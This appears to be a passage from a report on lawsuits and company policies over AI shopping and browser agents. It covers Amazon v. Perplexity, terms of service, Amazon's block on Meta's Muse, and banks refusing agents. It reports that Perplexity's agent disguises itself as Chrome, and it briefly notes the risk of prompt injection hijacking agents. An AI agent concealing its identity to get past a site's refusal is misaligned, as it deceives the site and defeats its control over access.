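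Amazon had a strong precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had let another company use their accounts. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank throws that person out, the friend's permission doesn't oblige it to let them back in.

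On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case to grant Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, and that Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers.

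The court rejected that view on 4 August and cancelled the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Comet sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that "whoever" means a person. It reasoned that the agent is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. The court credited the digital rights group EFF with the clearest explanation of the technology. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser.

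On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling depends on which computers communicate with Amazon's, so Amazon could undermine it by showing that the court misunderstood this.

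### Whether the user's permission is enough

The appeals court held that only the user had entered the website, so it didn't have to decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. In the earlier case's bank analogy, the friend walks into the bank alone while someone on the phone explains where to go.

That reasoning may not protect a cloud browser. When ChatGPT Work or Muse visits a shop, a computer belonging to the agent's maker or its supplier contacts the shop directly, and Ropes & Gray warn that this design could lead to a different result. A user could therefore give two agents the same instruction, and only one of the companies behind them would risk breaking an anti-hacking law. This distinction comes from the statute's wording and has little to do with what the user agreed to or what harm the website suffers.

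The court also noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. LinkedIn used its terms this way against hiQ, a company that copied its public profiles. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the same anti-hacking law, but then won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent ban. FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon* reports that Amazon's terms have required all AI agents to identify themselves since 4 March 2026.

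A contract claim could move the risk from Perplexity to its users, since they accepted Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), worries that people could face serious legal exposure unless they check the rules of every site they visit. Amazon would also be relying on terms that hardly any customer opens, so a customer's "agreement" not to use an agent is no more meaningful than their agreement to whatever the agent's setup screen permitted.

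Whatever the courts decide, a user's permission seems to justify an agent's use of that user's order history and money. It also answers Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's Comet may not choose the best price or delivery option, because shoppers are entitled to make poor choices. But it doesn't justify disguising the agent as Chrome. Amazon has its own interest in knowing what is operating inside its customers' accounts, especially since browser agents are open to prompt injection. Perplexity's best excuse for the disguise is that about one site in five refuses agents that identify themselves.

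### Companies that turn agents away

Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can't see stored passwords, but that doesn't contradict the complaint that it stores them. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

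Amazon hasn't always followed this principle. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes "Buy for Me", an Amazon agent that buys from other retailers' sites. In early 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products through it without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

Amazon also earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and adverts have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle. The appeals court sided with users on this point, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Amazon's security concerns may still be valid despite this commercial motive, but they would be more persuasive if it allowed access to any agent that identified itself and met published security rules.

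JPMorgan Chase has a stronger case for refusing agents. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let agents into customers' accounts to act on the customers' behalf (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). A hijacked shopping agent may order something the customer can return, but one in a bank account could send away the customer's savings. A blanket refusal still goes further than that danger requires, because an agent that can only read a balance can't move money.

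Ma reports that the network upgrades companies are making to block AI agents may be contributing to a surge in outages. If so, people who have never used agents are losing access to their accounts because other customers use them.

European law deals with this conflict for payment accounts. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must give a licensed payment or account-information service access to a customer's account if the customer explicitly consents. The service must identify itself to the bank, which can refuse only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. The directive gives no right of access to a background agent whose maker has no licence.
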